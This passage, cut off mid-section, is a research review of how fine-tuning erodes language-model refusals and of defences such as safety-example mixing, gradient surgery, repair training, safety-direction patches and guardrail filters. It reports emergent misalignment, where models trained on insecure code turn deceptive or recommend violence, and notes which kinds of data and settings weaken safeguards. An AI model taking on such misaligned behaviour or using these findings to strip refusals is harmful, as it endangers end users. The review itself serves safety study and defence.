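Training on professional subjects seems to do modest damage to safeguards on average. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) trained three models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on healthcare, legal and financial data. Among those with safety training, the harmful response rate rose by 3.3 points on average. The largest increase was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training. Adding misleading statements to the training data made no systematic difference.

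The same Gemma model also lost about six points on a truthfulness test after healthcare and financial training, while a Llama model gained about two points after legal and financial training. A test containing only harmful requests would not detect either change.

Published medical models show no clear trend either. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 of them with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models had lower violation rates. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 points lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Whether the medical version did better or worse depended largely on the model family. The models' makers may also have changed more than the subject matter of the training.

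### Full training, adapters and reinforcement

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report the most severe losses. Models that had answered almost none of the harmful requests answered up to 85.7 per cent of them after full training, which can change every weight, on 100 harmless examples. Training a LoRA adapter instead reduced the early damage, but this protection weakened as the training data grew. Guo and colleagues had done the safety training themselves for at least some of the models, and a commercial provider's safety training may be more robust.

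Earlier researchers had attributed the weakening of safeguards to a small number of unusual training examples. Guo and colleagues tested this with examples that conflicted strongly with the model's safety training, examples that conflicted with it least, and examples chosen at random. All three sets weakened the safeguards by a similar amount. If this holds more widely, screening out a few bad examples from the customer's file won't solve the problem.

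Reinforcement fine-tuning may weaken safeguards less than supervised fine-tuning does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied models that were rewarded with 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics or coding problem and 0 otherwise. The harmful response rate fell by an average of 3.2 points across several Qwen2.5 models and five lists of requests. It rose by about 25 points in two models that other teams had trained by supervised fine-tuning.

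Their explanation is that reinforcement fine-tuning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, the best the model can do under that penalty is to change the probability of each way of answering, r, to

p_new(r) = p_old(r) × exp(g(r) / β) ÷ Z.

Here g(r) is the chance that this way of answering earns the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training doesn't change the relative odds of two ways of answering that earn the same reward. If complying with a harmful request earns no more than refusing it, training should not change the refusal rate. A customer's grader might break this condition by rewarding, for instance, long and helpful-sounding answers.

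The average makes the method look slightly better than it should because it includes a specialist mathematics model whose harmful response rate on the longest list fell from 62.6 to 38 per cent. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is closer to what a customer would fine-tune, and its rate on that list rose from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent. The two supervised versions of the same model reached 27.5 and 50.3 per cent, but they were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Cho and colleagues did the work at AWS, which sells reinforcement fine-tuning.

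### Why refusals fail before knowledge does

Fine-tuning can damage a model's safeguards without making it perform badly at everything, which a customer might not expect. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on 100 harmless examples reduced accuracy on science questions by only about 10 per cent, while refusals collapsed.

To find out why, they measured how sensitive each part of the model was to small changes in its weights. In one component of the final layer, sensitivity rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals but only 1.2 for science answers. They also traced how the first word of the answer formed across the layers. The signal for refusing still grew, but the signal for complying appeared earlier and became stronger. The model therefore seems to keep its information about harmful requests but lose the tendency to act on it, which would explain why a few safety examples can restore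 refusals.

*DataShield* (2026) supports this account. After benign fine-tuning, the models' internal activity still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models were more likely to comply with the harmful ones. This helps explain why a model can do well on a customer's ordinary quality tests and still be unsafe.

### The study of 150 checkpoints

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how much these measurements depend on chance. They trained two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They ran each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. They saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, which gave 100 checkpoints. They produced another 50 by training the Llama model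 on its own answers.

The test was SORRY-Bench, a list of 440 requests in 44 categories, and a language model trained on human-labelled answers judged the responses. Fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca raised the harmful response rate substantially in every case, but by varying amounts. After four epochs on Dolly, two Llama models that differed only in their random seeds answered 73 and 82 per cent of the requests.

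Testing one model five times also gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for base models. In one example, a model answered a racist request with a reprimand in one run and with the requested abuse in another. A higher temperature raised the Llama models' average rate but had no visible effect on the Mistral models.

More epochs either increased the damage or left it at the same raised level. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, from the same Canadian research council, later found that safety tended to recover with more epochs. Qi and colleagues had seen harmful answers decline slightly with more epochs, perhaps because overtrained models answer everything badly. Because these results are inconsistent, a platform can't set one number of epochs that is safe for every customer.

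The experiment with the model's own answers helps separate the effect of the data from the effect of training itself. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones Llama had written. Training on these answers did much less damage to safety than training on the originals, and one epoch on the Dolly questions even improved it. New content or a new style of answer therefore seems to cause most of the damage.

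Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but they link to Meta's and Mistral's versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, the models had little safety training to lose, and part of the increase may have come from the models learning to follow instructions.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, and it became slightly safer on average. OpenAI's log showed a policy evaluation that ran for about 13 minutes after training. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added further protections, but they couldn't see what it had done. Even so, the fine-tuned models sometimes produced threats and insults that the base model had not.

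OpenAI also warned the team that its account had generated political campaigning material, almost certainly because SORRY-Bench contains ten requests on that subject. The team had to drop those requests, so abuse monitoring has already conflicted with safety testing in practice.

### What chance does to a pass mark

OpenAI and Microsoft compare a fine-tuned model's test results with a threshold to decide whether the customer can use the model. When the results are close to the threshold, chance can determine whether the model passes.

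Suppose a platform sends 200 requests and blocks any model that answers more than 5 per cent of them harmfully. If each answer is an independent draw, a model with a true harmful-answer rate of 4 per cent will fail 18 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 6 per cent will pass 34 per cent of the time. If the owner of the second model retrains it with new seeds and its true rate stays at 6 per cent, the chance of at least one pass in three attempts is 71 per cent.

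A list of 1,000 requests would cut the two error rates to about 5 and 10 per cent. Sending each request several times would also catch models that refuse only some of the time. The platform should test at the temperature the customer will use. It should also keep the scores of failed attempts, because a pass on the third try is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

### Judges, requests and real use

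A larger test doesn't correct scoring errors. Paramkusham's software searched for refusal phrases typed with straight apostrophes, but Llama 3.2 1B often used curly ones. The software missed those refusals and reported a harmful response rate several times too high, which looked like a collapse in safety until Paramkusham found the mistake.

Judges can also measure different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used one judge to detect harmful content and another to detect compliance. As Llama-1B trained on Alpaca, it often became safer by the first measure while complying more by the second. Both results could be correct, because a model can answer a dangerous question with a harmless warning.

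The choice of test requests can also reverse a result. After mathematics training, Llama-8B was safer than its base model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a list of requests with clearly harmful intent. If a platform reports only "pass", the customer can't see such differences between tests.

All these lists also differ from a customer's traffic. They consist mainly of blunt, single requests in English, whereas a bank's chatbot receives mostly ordinary questions, works under standing instructions and may have guardrails. The harmful response rate is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but it doesn't predict how often end users will see a harmful answer. Most of the evidence also comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. These are reasonably similar to many of the models customers can now fine-tune, but results from them are weak evidence about the strongest closed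 models.

### Bad behaviour outside the training subject

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from a narrow training subject to unrelated ones. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, then asked it open questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time on eight selected questions, for example by recommending violence as a way to make quick money. The change did not appear in a control model trained on secure code, or in one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class.

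Other teams have since produced the effect with incorrect advice, with models that learned to cheat a grader, and even with examples that look harmless one by one. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran the broadest comparison, training eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 items and left out any item on the same subject as the training data. They express each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

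shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result.

| Model | Average shift | Deception | Dangerous content | Change in coherent answers, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.28 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.17 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.08 | −14.2 |
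| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.11 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.09 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.1 |

Being larger did not clearly protect a model, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama had the second-largest shift. The two newest models changed least. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little because its unusual design meant that the adapter reached only some of the components that relate words to one another. Ministral's result may be too high, because it also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so the figures are subject to the seed problem that Fraser and colleagues found.

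The controls are the strongest part of the study. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same questions paired with good answers, and the average shift was close to zero. Benign fine-tuning did little harm in these runs, which used a low learning rate and a single epoch.

The eight questions from the original research were a weak test. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to them but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Models with identical scores on the eight questions often differed widely in deception.

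There are three main explanations for emergent misalignment. One is that the model can already imitate a malicious character, and training on bad examples strengthens that tendency. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity that seem to correspond to this character, and adjusting those patterns can change the model's behaviour. Another is that the model responds to the intent implied by its training data, which would explain why training on insecure code did not cause the misalignment when the user in the examples had asked for such code. The third is that the misalignment comes from the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues note that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data, so nobody can yet choose between them.

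The base model clearly affects the results of fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward. A provider could perhaps use such predictions to choose test questions.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to small details of the training data. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

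For ordinary customers, the danger is training data that is wrong but not offensive. A software company's old code may contain security holes, and a support team's records may contain bad advice. A customer's file would probably contain a smaller share of bad answers than the datasets in these experiments, so the effect might be weaker. But a screen for violence, hate or sexual content would pass such a file, and the platform usually can't tell whether the advice in it is correct, so the customer has to check the advice before uploading the file.

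## Experiments on protections built into the training process

A fine-tuning job offers three chances to protect a model's safeguards. Before training, someone can remove risky examples from the data. During training, whoever runs the job can add safety examples, limit how far the weights move or choose gentler settings. After training, anyone who has the weights, or who can order another short job, can try to repair the model. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, and most do well in their inventors' own tests. It is less clear how well they work when others use them, or how much they help when the customer's data are harmless.

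### Who the research assumes is responsible

Most of these papers give the whole task to the provider. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) places the burden on the provider, *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) refers to providers' direct responsibility, and *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) refers to their "complete responsibility". Their reasoning is that the provider trains and hosts the model, so harmful answers could expose it to legal liability. Amazon's terms, by contrast, hold the customer responsible for what the model writes.

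In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to Amazon's position. They built a software library that measures lost refusals and collects repair methods. They think the developer who fine-tuned the model is usually best placed to repair it, because the damage is in that developer's copy.

The assumption that the platform carries all the responsibility also affects the experiments. Such a platform worries most about customers who upload harmful examples, so researchers typically add these to the training file, often making up 5 to 25 per cent of it. Results on files without harmful examples matter more for ordinary customers but are often less impressive.

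### Screening the data before training

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary filters, which look for offensive text, and AI models used as safety judges have difficulty detecting training examples that contain nothing harmful but still weaken a model's refusals.

The platform can instead estimate how each of the customer's examples would change the model. It computes the example's gradient, a list of numbers that shows how training on the example would adjust each weight, and compares it with the gradients for known harmful answers and for refusals. Examples that would push the weights towards the harmful answers and away from the refusals get a high risk score, and the platform can remove them or have someone review them.

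*Follow the Gradient* describes an earlier experiment by He and colleagues in which 100 harmless-looking examples with high scores raised the harmful response rate above 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for 100 random ones. Guo and colleagues, however, found that random examples did about as much harm as selected ones. The first result suggests that screening out high-scoring examples could prevent most of the damage, but the benefit may depend on the model or the scoring method.

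*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) uses a similar score and finds that it carries over between models of different designs and sizes. A platform might therefore be able to score a file with a small model before training a large one. Scoring requires access to a model's weights, so customers of closed models can't score files with the model they are tuning.

### Adding safety examples

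The most common protection during training is to teach the customer's task and the refusals together:

total loss = task loss + λ × safety loss

The task loss measures how badly the model fits the customer's examples. The safety loss measures how badly it fits a second set, usually harmful requests paired with refusals, and λ sets how much the safety loss counts toward the total. Suppose a change to the weights would lower the task loss by 0.10 and raise the safety loss by 0.04. The total would fall by 0.06 if λ = 1, so training would tend to make the change, but it would rise by 0.02 if λ = 3, so training would tend to avoid it.

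SafeInstruct mixes refusals into the customer's file. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, tested it on Llama-3-8B with 1,000 clean mathematics examples. With the refusals, the harmful response rate was 1.0 per cent rather than 2.2, and accuracy was 44.4 per cent rather than 41.1. Customers can add refusals themselves on any service that accepts their file. However, *AsFT* (2025) reports that the method works only within a narrow range of learning rates and that harmful answers rise quickly outside it.

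*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that an average can hide declines in safety. A model may refuse fraud requests more firmly than before but start answering some requests about self-harm, and still have the same average safety loss as the original. The paper proposes limiting the share of safety examples on which the model gets worse.

### Removing conflicts between task and safety

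Yi and colleagues' method, gradient surgery, deals with training steps in which the customer's task and the safety examples pull the weights in opposite directions. At each step the platform computes one gradient for the task and one for safety, and multiplies them together entry by entry and adds up the results (the dot product). If the total is negative, the two conflict, and the platform removes the conflicting part of the task gradient:

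new task gradient = g_task − [(g_task · g_safety) ÷ ‖g_safety‖²] × g_safety

For example, a model with two weights might have a task gradient of (3, −1) and a safety gradient of (0, 1). The dot product is 3 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, and the squared length of the safety gradient is 1, so the new task gradient is (3, −1) + (0, 1) = (3, 0). The task keeps its full effect on the first weight and no longer pushes the second against the safety gradient. The platform then adds the safety gradient, which gives (3, 1) if λ is 1. Without surgery, adding the two original gradients would give (3, 0), because the task gradient would cancel the safety gradient's effect on the second weight.

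Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of short texts, with harmful examples making up 5 to 25 per cent of the training data. Gradient surgery cut the average harmful response rate from 49.4 to 4.0 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 94.3 to 93.7 per cent. Twenty safety examples were enough. The full version used nearly four times as much computing as ordinary training, measured as memory multiplied by time. A lighter version used twice as much as ordinary training and left the harmful response rate at 11.7 per cent in the test that compared computing use.

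The method has less to correct in benign fine-tuning. Yi and colleagues found that the two gradients didn't conflict on average when the file was clean. When Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B with clean mathematics data, it reduced the harmful response rate from 15.1 to 13.1 per cent but lowered accuracy by almost five points, which is a large loss for an ordinary customer in return for very little protection.

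### Starting again with a teacher

Ham and colleagues argue that a safety-trained model is a poor starting point for learning a new task. Their method, Refusal-Teacher, goes back to the model as it was before its safety training:

1. The provider trains a separate teacher model on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests with helpful answers.
2. The teacher checks the customer's file and drops any request that produces internal activity like that of a harmful one.
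3. The untrained model learns the customer's task and the teacher's refusals at the same time.

When fine-tuning on clean mathematics data, Ham and colleagues report a harmful response rate of 0.9 per cent and accuracy of 48.8 per cent with their method, compared with 2.2 and 41.1 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. When half the data was harmful, the harmful response rate was 0.9 per cent with their method and 71.3 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. But on the clean data, a simpler version with no teacher did just as well on safety (0.7 per cent) and nearly as well on accuracy (46.9 per cent).

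The teacher's filter caught almost every harmful request, but it also rejected some harmless ones. It passed 97.7 per cent of the mathematics questions but only 77 per cent of the harmless requests in a more varied collection, so a customer fine-tuning a general-purpose assistant could lose nearly a quarter of its harmless data.

Refusal-Teacher also replaces the provider's own safety training with 10,000 examples. That may be reasonable for the models Ham and colleagues trained themselves, but it would be risky for a commercial model. For closed models, only the provider has the weights from before safety training.

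### Watching where the model's attention goes

Liu and colleagues' method, Surgery, acts on attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads give a large share of their attention to a single token, often the first, which researchers call the attention sink. For each head, Liu and colleagues measure the attention going to the sink when the model reads harmful answers, and subtract the same figure for refusals. They call the result d. Fine-tuning on more harmful data left more heads with a positive d, so they add a penalty for positive values:

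total loss = task loss + λ × average over all heads of max(0, d)

If a model had two heads, with d at 0.02 and −0.01, the average would be 0.01. With λ at the recommended setting of 300, the penalty would be 3.

After fine-tuning on clean mathematics data, Llama-3-8B had a harmful response rate of 5.5 per cent with Surgery and 15.1 per cent without protection. Accuracy was also two points higher with Surgery, but training took about a quarter longer and needed 5 per cent more memory. Among the methods Liu and colleagues compared, Surgery had the best combination of safety and training efficiency for benign fine-tuning.

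There are reasons to wait before relying on Surgery. The comparison has no figure for the model before fine-tuning, so Surgery may have increased the model's original caution as well as preserving it. The right λ also seems to vary between models. Raising it from 300 to 500 made Llama slightly safer but doubled Qwen2.5-14B's harmful response rate. Finally, the paper gives two opposite accounts of what happens when the suspect heads are switched off, which makes its explanation weaker than its results.

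### Limits on movement and cautious settings

A blunter approach is to keep the weights, or the model's internal activity, close to where they started. In Ham and colleagues' comparison, one such method, LDIFS, cut the harmful response rate to 1.0 per cent with clean training data, but it also cut accuracy from 41.1 to 18.0 per cent because the constraint limits how much the model can learn. AsFT, a more selective method, penalises only changes that would move the weights out of a narrow region in which the model stays safe. In Liu and colleagues' test with clean training data, it made almost no difference to safety, and accuracy fell by 17 points. That fall may be a fluke, since accuracy held up when a tenth of the training data was harmful.

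Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, think much of this machinery is unnecessary. They argue that poor training settings, more than any unavoidable trade-off, often cause the loss of safety. In tests on Llama models with Dolly, Alpaca and a third instruction collection, ORCA, they chose the settings more carefully and kept a moving average of the weights:

average ← β × average + (1 − β) × current weights

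If β is 0.9, each update moves the average only a tenth of the way towards the newest weights, so a sudden change during training has little effect on the average. The method needs no safety examples, and they report that it outperformed methods that do. However, they detected unsafe answers by matching keywords, which can go badly wrong, as Paramkusham's trouble with curly apostrophes shows.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, seem to disagree. They derive theoretical limits on how much safety and task performance a model can have together. These limits depend partly on how similar the safety data are to the customer's data. Both could be right, since a limit may exist while careless settings leave a model well short of it, with room to improve both safety and task performance.

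Liu and colleagues' results show both situations. They trained Llama-3-8B at three learning rates, without any protection, on a file in which a tenth of the examples were harmful.

| Learning rate | Harmful response rate | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 14.8% | 47.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 27.6% | 64.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 43.2% | 8.7% |

The highest rate is worse on both accuracy and safety, so a platform can steer customers away from it without sacrificing either. One of the other two rates gives 17 points more accuracy than the other but 13 points less safety, so customers face a trade-off whatever default the platform sets.

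One early protection adds no expense. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) recommends leaving any safety instruction out of the training examples and adding it to the system prompt once the model is in use. In one setting, a model fine-tuned and prompted this way answered only 0.17 per cent of a list of directly harmful requests. When Yi and colleagues later tested the method on Gemma-3-4B with partly harmful training data, it cut the average harmful response rate from 49.4 to 11.7 per cent and lowered accuracy by about a point. On most services, the customer has to remember to apply the method.

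### Repairing a finished model

Zhang and colleagues repair a fine-tuned model by briefly training it again, for ten passes, on a single harmful request paired with a refusal. An algorithm picks this example from 256 candidates, chosen to restore the original model's refusals without affecting the skill learned in fine-tuning. They tested the repair after benign fine-tuning on writing database queries (SQL) and on summarising conversations.

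| Harmful response rate, per cent | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| After training on SQL | 18.5 | 34.5 | 27.0 |
| SQL model after repair | 0.0 | 17.0 | 9.7 |
| After training on summaries | 30.9 | 45.2 | 33.9 |
| Summary model after repair | 0.0 | 18.5 | 10.3 |

Performance on the customer's task fell by at most 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that the changes needed to restore refusals lie in a few directions, nearly opposite to those in which harmful training moves the weights, so a small adjustment has a large effect. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model without erasing it.

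The repair also works without access to the weights. Zhang and colleagues tested it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as any customer could have done. Training GPT-4.1 on SQL raised its harmful response rate from 0 to 12.4 per cent. Repairing it with ten examples, the service's minimum, returned the rate to 0 and took what they estimated was less than a minute of computing.

In every case in the table, though, the repaired model answered fewer harmful requests than the original had. It may have become more cautious in general, which would annoy end users whose harmless questions sound alarming. The scores for SQL, general knowledge and conversation in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison would not reveal such a change.

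Other repairs edit the weights directly. Seth and colleagues describe methods that take the weights of a model with safety training, subtract the weights of the same model without it, and add the difference to the fine-tuned model. This takes seconds, but it requires both the model with safety training and the one without.

### A patch for models that no platform has checked

Many organisations download models that strangers have already fine-tuned, often with no record of the training data, and never do any fine-tuning themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026), of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, audited a group of these models and built a patch that downloaders can apply.

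The study started with about 2,700 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that derive from four small base models. It selected well-documented examples of different kinds, focusing on descendants of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and later added four fine-tuned versions each of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen. Fifteen public test sets with 12,538 requests measured whether the models refused harmful requests, refused to help with cyberattacks, and answered harmless requests, as well as their general knowledge and reasoning.

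The patch strengthens a "safety direction" inside the model. To find it, Han and Takahashi give the original safety-trained model several thousand harmful and harmless requests, record its internal activity at the end of each, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. They scale the result to length 1 and call it v. They then change selected weight matrices W:

new W = W + λ × v(vᵀW)

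The patch amplifies the part of a matrix's output that lies in the direction of v. If v is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2, an output of (2, 1) becomes (2.4, 1). The patch has the form of a very small LoRA adapter, so a user can attach or remove it. Finding v takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor for the small models, and one patch fits every fine-tuned version of the same base model.

Each cell in the table gives the average score of the original model, then of its fine-tuned versions, then of those versions with the patch. Higher scores are better throughout.

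| Base model | Refuses harm | Refuses cyberattacks | Answers harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 → 50.9 → 59.3 | 61.0 → 56.1 → 59.1 | 27.4 → 30.0 → 27.9 | 16.9 → 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 → 64.7 → 68.2 | 62.3 → 60.1 → 69.0 | 46.4 → 26.3 → 24.4 | 31.2 → 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 → 66.0 → 67.2 | 74.9 → 66.6 → 70.5 | 35.1 → 31.3 → 26.9 | 36.5 → 23.1 → 24.7 |
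| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 → 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.5 → 66.6 → 69.6 | 44.6 → 41.1 → 33.5 | 51.4 → 43.0 → 40.5 |

The audit found no general collapse of safety. Fine-tuning damaged knowledge and reasoning more than safety, and the small Qwen models became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The losses for Llama-3.2-1B are overstated because Han and Takahashi count a version that never had safety training as one of the eight fine-tuned models. Without it, the average loss on harmful requests falls from 4.9 points to 3.1, and the loss on cyberattacks falls from 4.8 to 0.6. The sample also includes models that their makers deliberately weakened, so it can't show how often ordinary fine-tuning makes a public model unsafe.

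Neither the makers' statements about safety nor a comparison of each model's safety direction with the original model's predicted the scores well, so a user has to test the model.

The patch made the average model safer in all four groups, but at 27 billion parameters it also lowered scores on harmless requests by more than seven points. Three of the Llama-3.2-1B models did worse overall with the patch than without it. For one of them, computing v with everyday instructions as the harmless requests changed the patch's overall effect from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.5.

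Han and Takahashi also tested two older repairs on the same Llama-3.2-1B models. RESTA, which adds a safety difference to the weights in the way Seth and colleagues describe, improved refusals of harmful requests by 5.9 points, compared with 8.5 for the new patch. RESTA also slightly improved the answers to harmless requests, and it tied with the new patch overall. SafetyLock, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, did about as well as RESTA on harmful requests but lost almost 14 points on harmless ones.

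These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scoring. Three AI judges labelled every answer, and all three agreed on only 22 per cent of them. Using only one judge could turn the measured safety gain into a loss. The requests used to find v came from the same test sets as those used to score the patch, so the benefit may be smaller on other requests.

Han and Takahashi advise testing a model with and without the patch before any high-stakes use. They would accept an untested patch only for lower-stakes uses or as a stopgap until an audit. The same technique could weaken refusals instead of strengthening them, so Han and Takahashi plan to release the patches in stages, after a review for misuse.

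### Automated audits

A platform could also have an AI agent examine each fine-tuning job before the customer can use the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) report that their best version detected 56.2 per cent of malicious jobs with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The false-alarm rate reflects one false alarm in 100 audits of five harmless models.

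If both rates held in practice, and 10 of a platform's 10,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. The agent is also unsuited to the problem most customers face, because Egler and colleagues found that subtle, accidental losses from benign fine-tuning remain hard to classify.

### What happens in other researchers' hands

Researchers who propose a new method usually test older ones for comparison, which provides some independent evidence about the older methods. Three of the papers report such comparisons with clean training data. Among the methods in the table, Lisa alternates between training on the customer's examples and on safety examples, ConstrainedSFT limits changes to the first few tokens of an answer, and DSS determines token by token what the model should learn. Vaccine strengthens the model before fine-tuning, and Antidote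 removes harmful weights afterwards.

| Harmful response rate on clean data, per cent | Zhang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B, SQL | Liu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, mathematics | Ham and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 15.4 | 15.1 | 2.2 |
| Lisa | 12.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 |
| ConstrainedSFT | 3.3 | 13.5 | — |
| DSS | 0.0 | 13.5 | — |
| Vaccine | 14.6 | — | 1.3 |
| Antidote | 10.8 | — | 4.5 |

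Lisa gives a modest benefit each time. DSS looks perfect in one study and nearly useless in another, and Antidote made safety worse in Ham and colleagues' test. Results vary as much when only part of the training file is harmful. *Safety Anchor* (2026) tested Vaccine on Qwen2.5-7B with a file that was 5 per cent harmful and measured a harmful response rate of 54.8 per cent, not far below the 66.5 per cent without protection. With gradient surgery, Llama-3-8B had an average rate of 2.9 per cent in the inventors' sentiment test and 16.1 per cent in Liu and colleagues' version of it.

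Fraser and colleagues point out that differences in training settings, judges and temperature make such studies hard to compare. Comparisons may also be skewed because researchers have more reason to find good settings for their own method than for a competitor's.

### Which protections could be defaults today

| Protection | Extra computing | Change in task accuracy | What it needs | Tested by outsiders? | Default today? |
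|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious learning rate | None | Lower if the rate is too cautious | Nothing | Partly | Yes |
| Added safety examples | A little | From −4 to +3 points | 20 to 100 public examples | Yes | Yes |
| Safety instruction added only in use | None | 1 to 4 points lower | A written instruction | Yes | As advice to customers |
| Brief repair | Minutes | At most 0.3 points lower | 1 to 10 examples | No | After a failed safety test |
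| Surgery | About a quarter more time | Small | Public harmful answers and refusals | No | Not yet |
| Gradient surgery | 2 to 8 times as much, depending on the measure | Up to 5 points lower | About 20 public examples | Yes, with weaker results | No |
| Refusal-Teacher | A second model to train | Higher | Weights from before safety training | No | No |
| Gradient-based screening | A gradient for every example | Unclear | Model weights | Conflicting evidence | No |
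| Safety Direction Adapter | Minutes per base model | Mixed | The original model's weights | No | No, but open to customers |
| Automated audit | An AI agent's work on each job | None | The data and both models | No | Only to prompt human review |

Added safety examples are the best candidate. They are cheap and publicly available, and a cloud platform can use them on another company's model without that company's help. The benefit on clean data is small in absolute terms, but so are the drawbacks. Customers would still need a way to opt out, because training a model to refuse could interfere with a product such as Ayala's classifier of violent text.

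A brief repair makes more sense after a failed test than as a step in every job. The platform could run the repair itself, rather than leaving the customer to fix a blocked model, then test the model again and offer the customer the result. It should use different harmful requests for the repair and the test, or the model may pass only because it has already seen the test requests. It should also test the model on harmless requests that sound dangerous, as Seth and colleagues do, since a model that refuses everything would pass a test that contains only harmful ones.

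## Tests of guardrail tools that filter requests and answers

A guardrail is separate from the model, so it can keep working after fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. But every guardrail blocks some harmless requests, and customers on Amazon's and Google's platforms have to turn on most of the filtering themselves.

### How a guardrail decides

An end user's request first goes to a classifier, which is usually much smaller than the model that will answer. The classifier gives the text a score for each category of harm, such as violence or self-harm. If a score exceeds the threshold for its category, the guardrail blocks the request. Otherwise the main model writes an answer, and the classifier scores that as well. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write the rule for answers as

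G(y) = y if S(y) ≤ τ, and nothing otherwise.

Here y is the model's answer, S(y) is its score, τ is the threshold and G(y) is what the end user sees. Lowering τ blocks more of the harmful answers and also more of the harmless ones.

The score can measure how severe the harm is or how likely the text is to be harmful. Microsoft's filters for its Azure cloud grade text by severity, from safe to high, in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Amazon's grade it by confidence. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter at low strength blocks only text classified as harmful with high confidence, while one at high strength also blocks text classified with lower confidence. In an example from Google's *Safety settings*, "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second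 describes something worse. A filter based only on probability could therefore block the first and allow the second.

Fine-tuning a model doesn't change its guardrail, because the guardrail's classifier has its own weights. On Azure, a guardrail is a named policy that customers can assign to a deployment. If a customer runs the fine-tuned weights on its own machines, the policy no longer applies. The customer can replace it with a downloadable classifier or keep using a cloud company's guardrail. Amazon's guardrails, for example, can check text without calling a model on Bedrock. In either case, the customer has to know that the protection is gone and restore it.

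### Who has to switch it on

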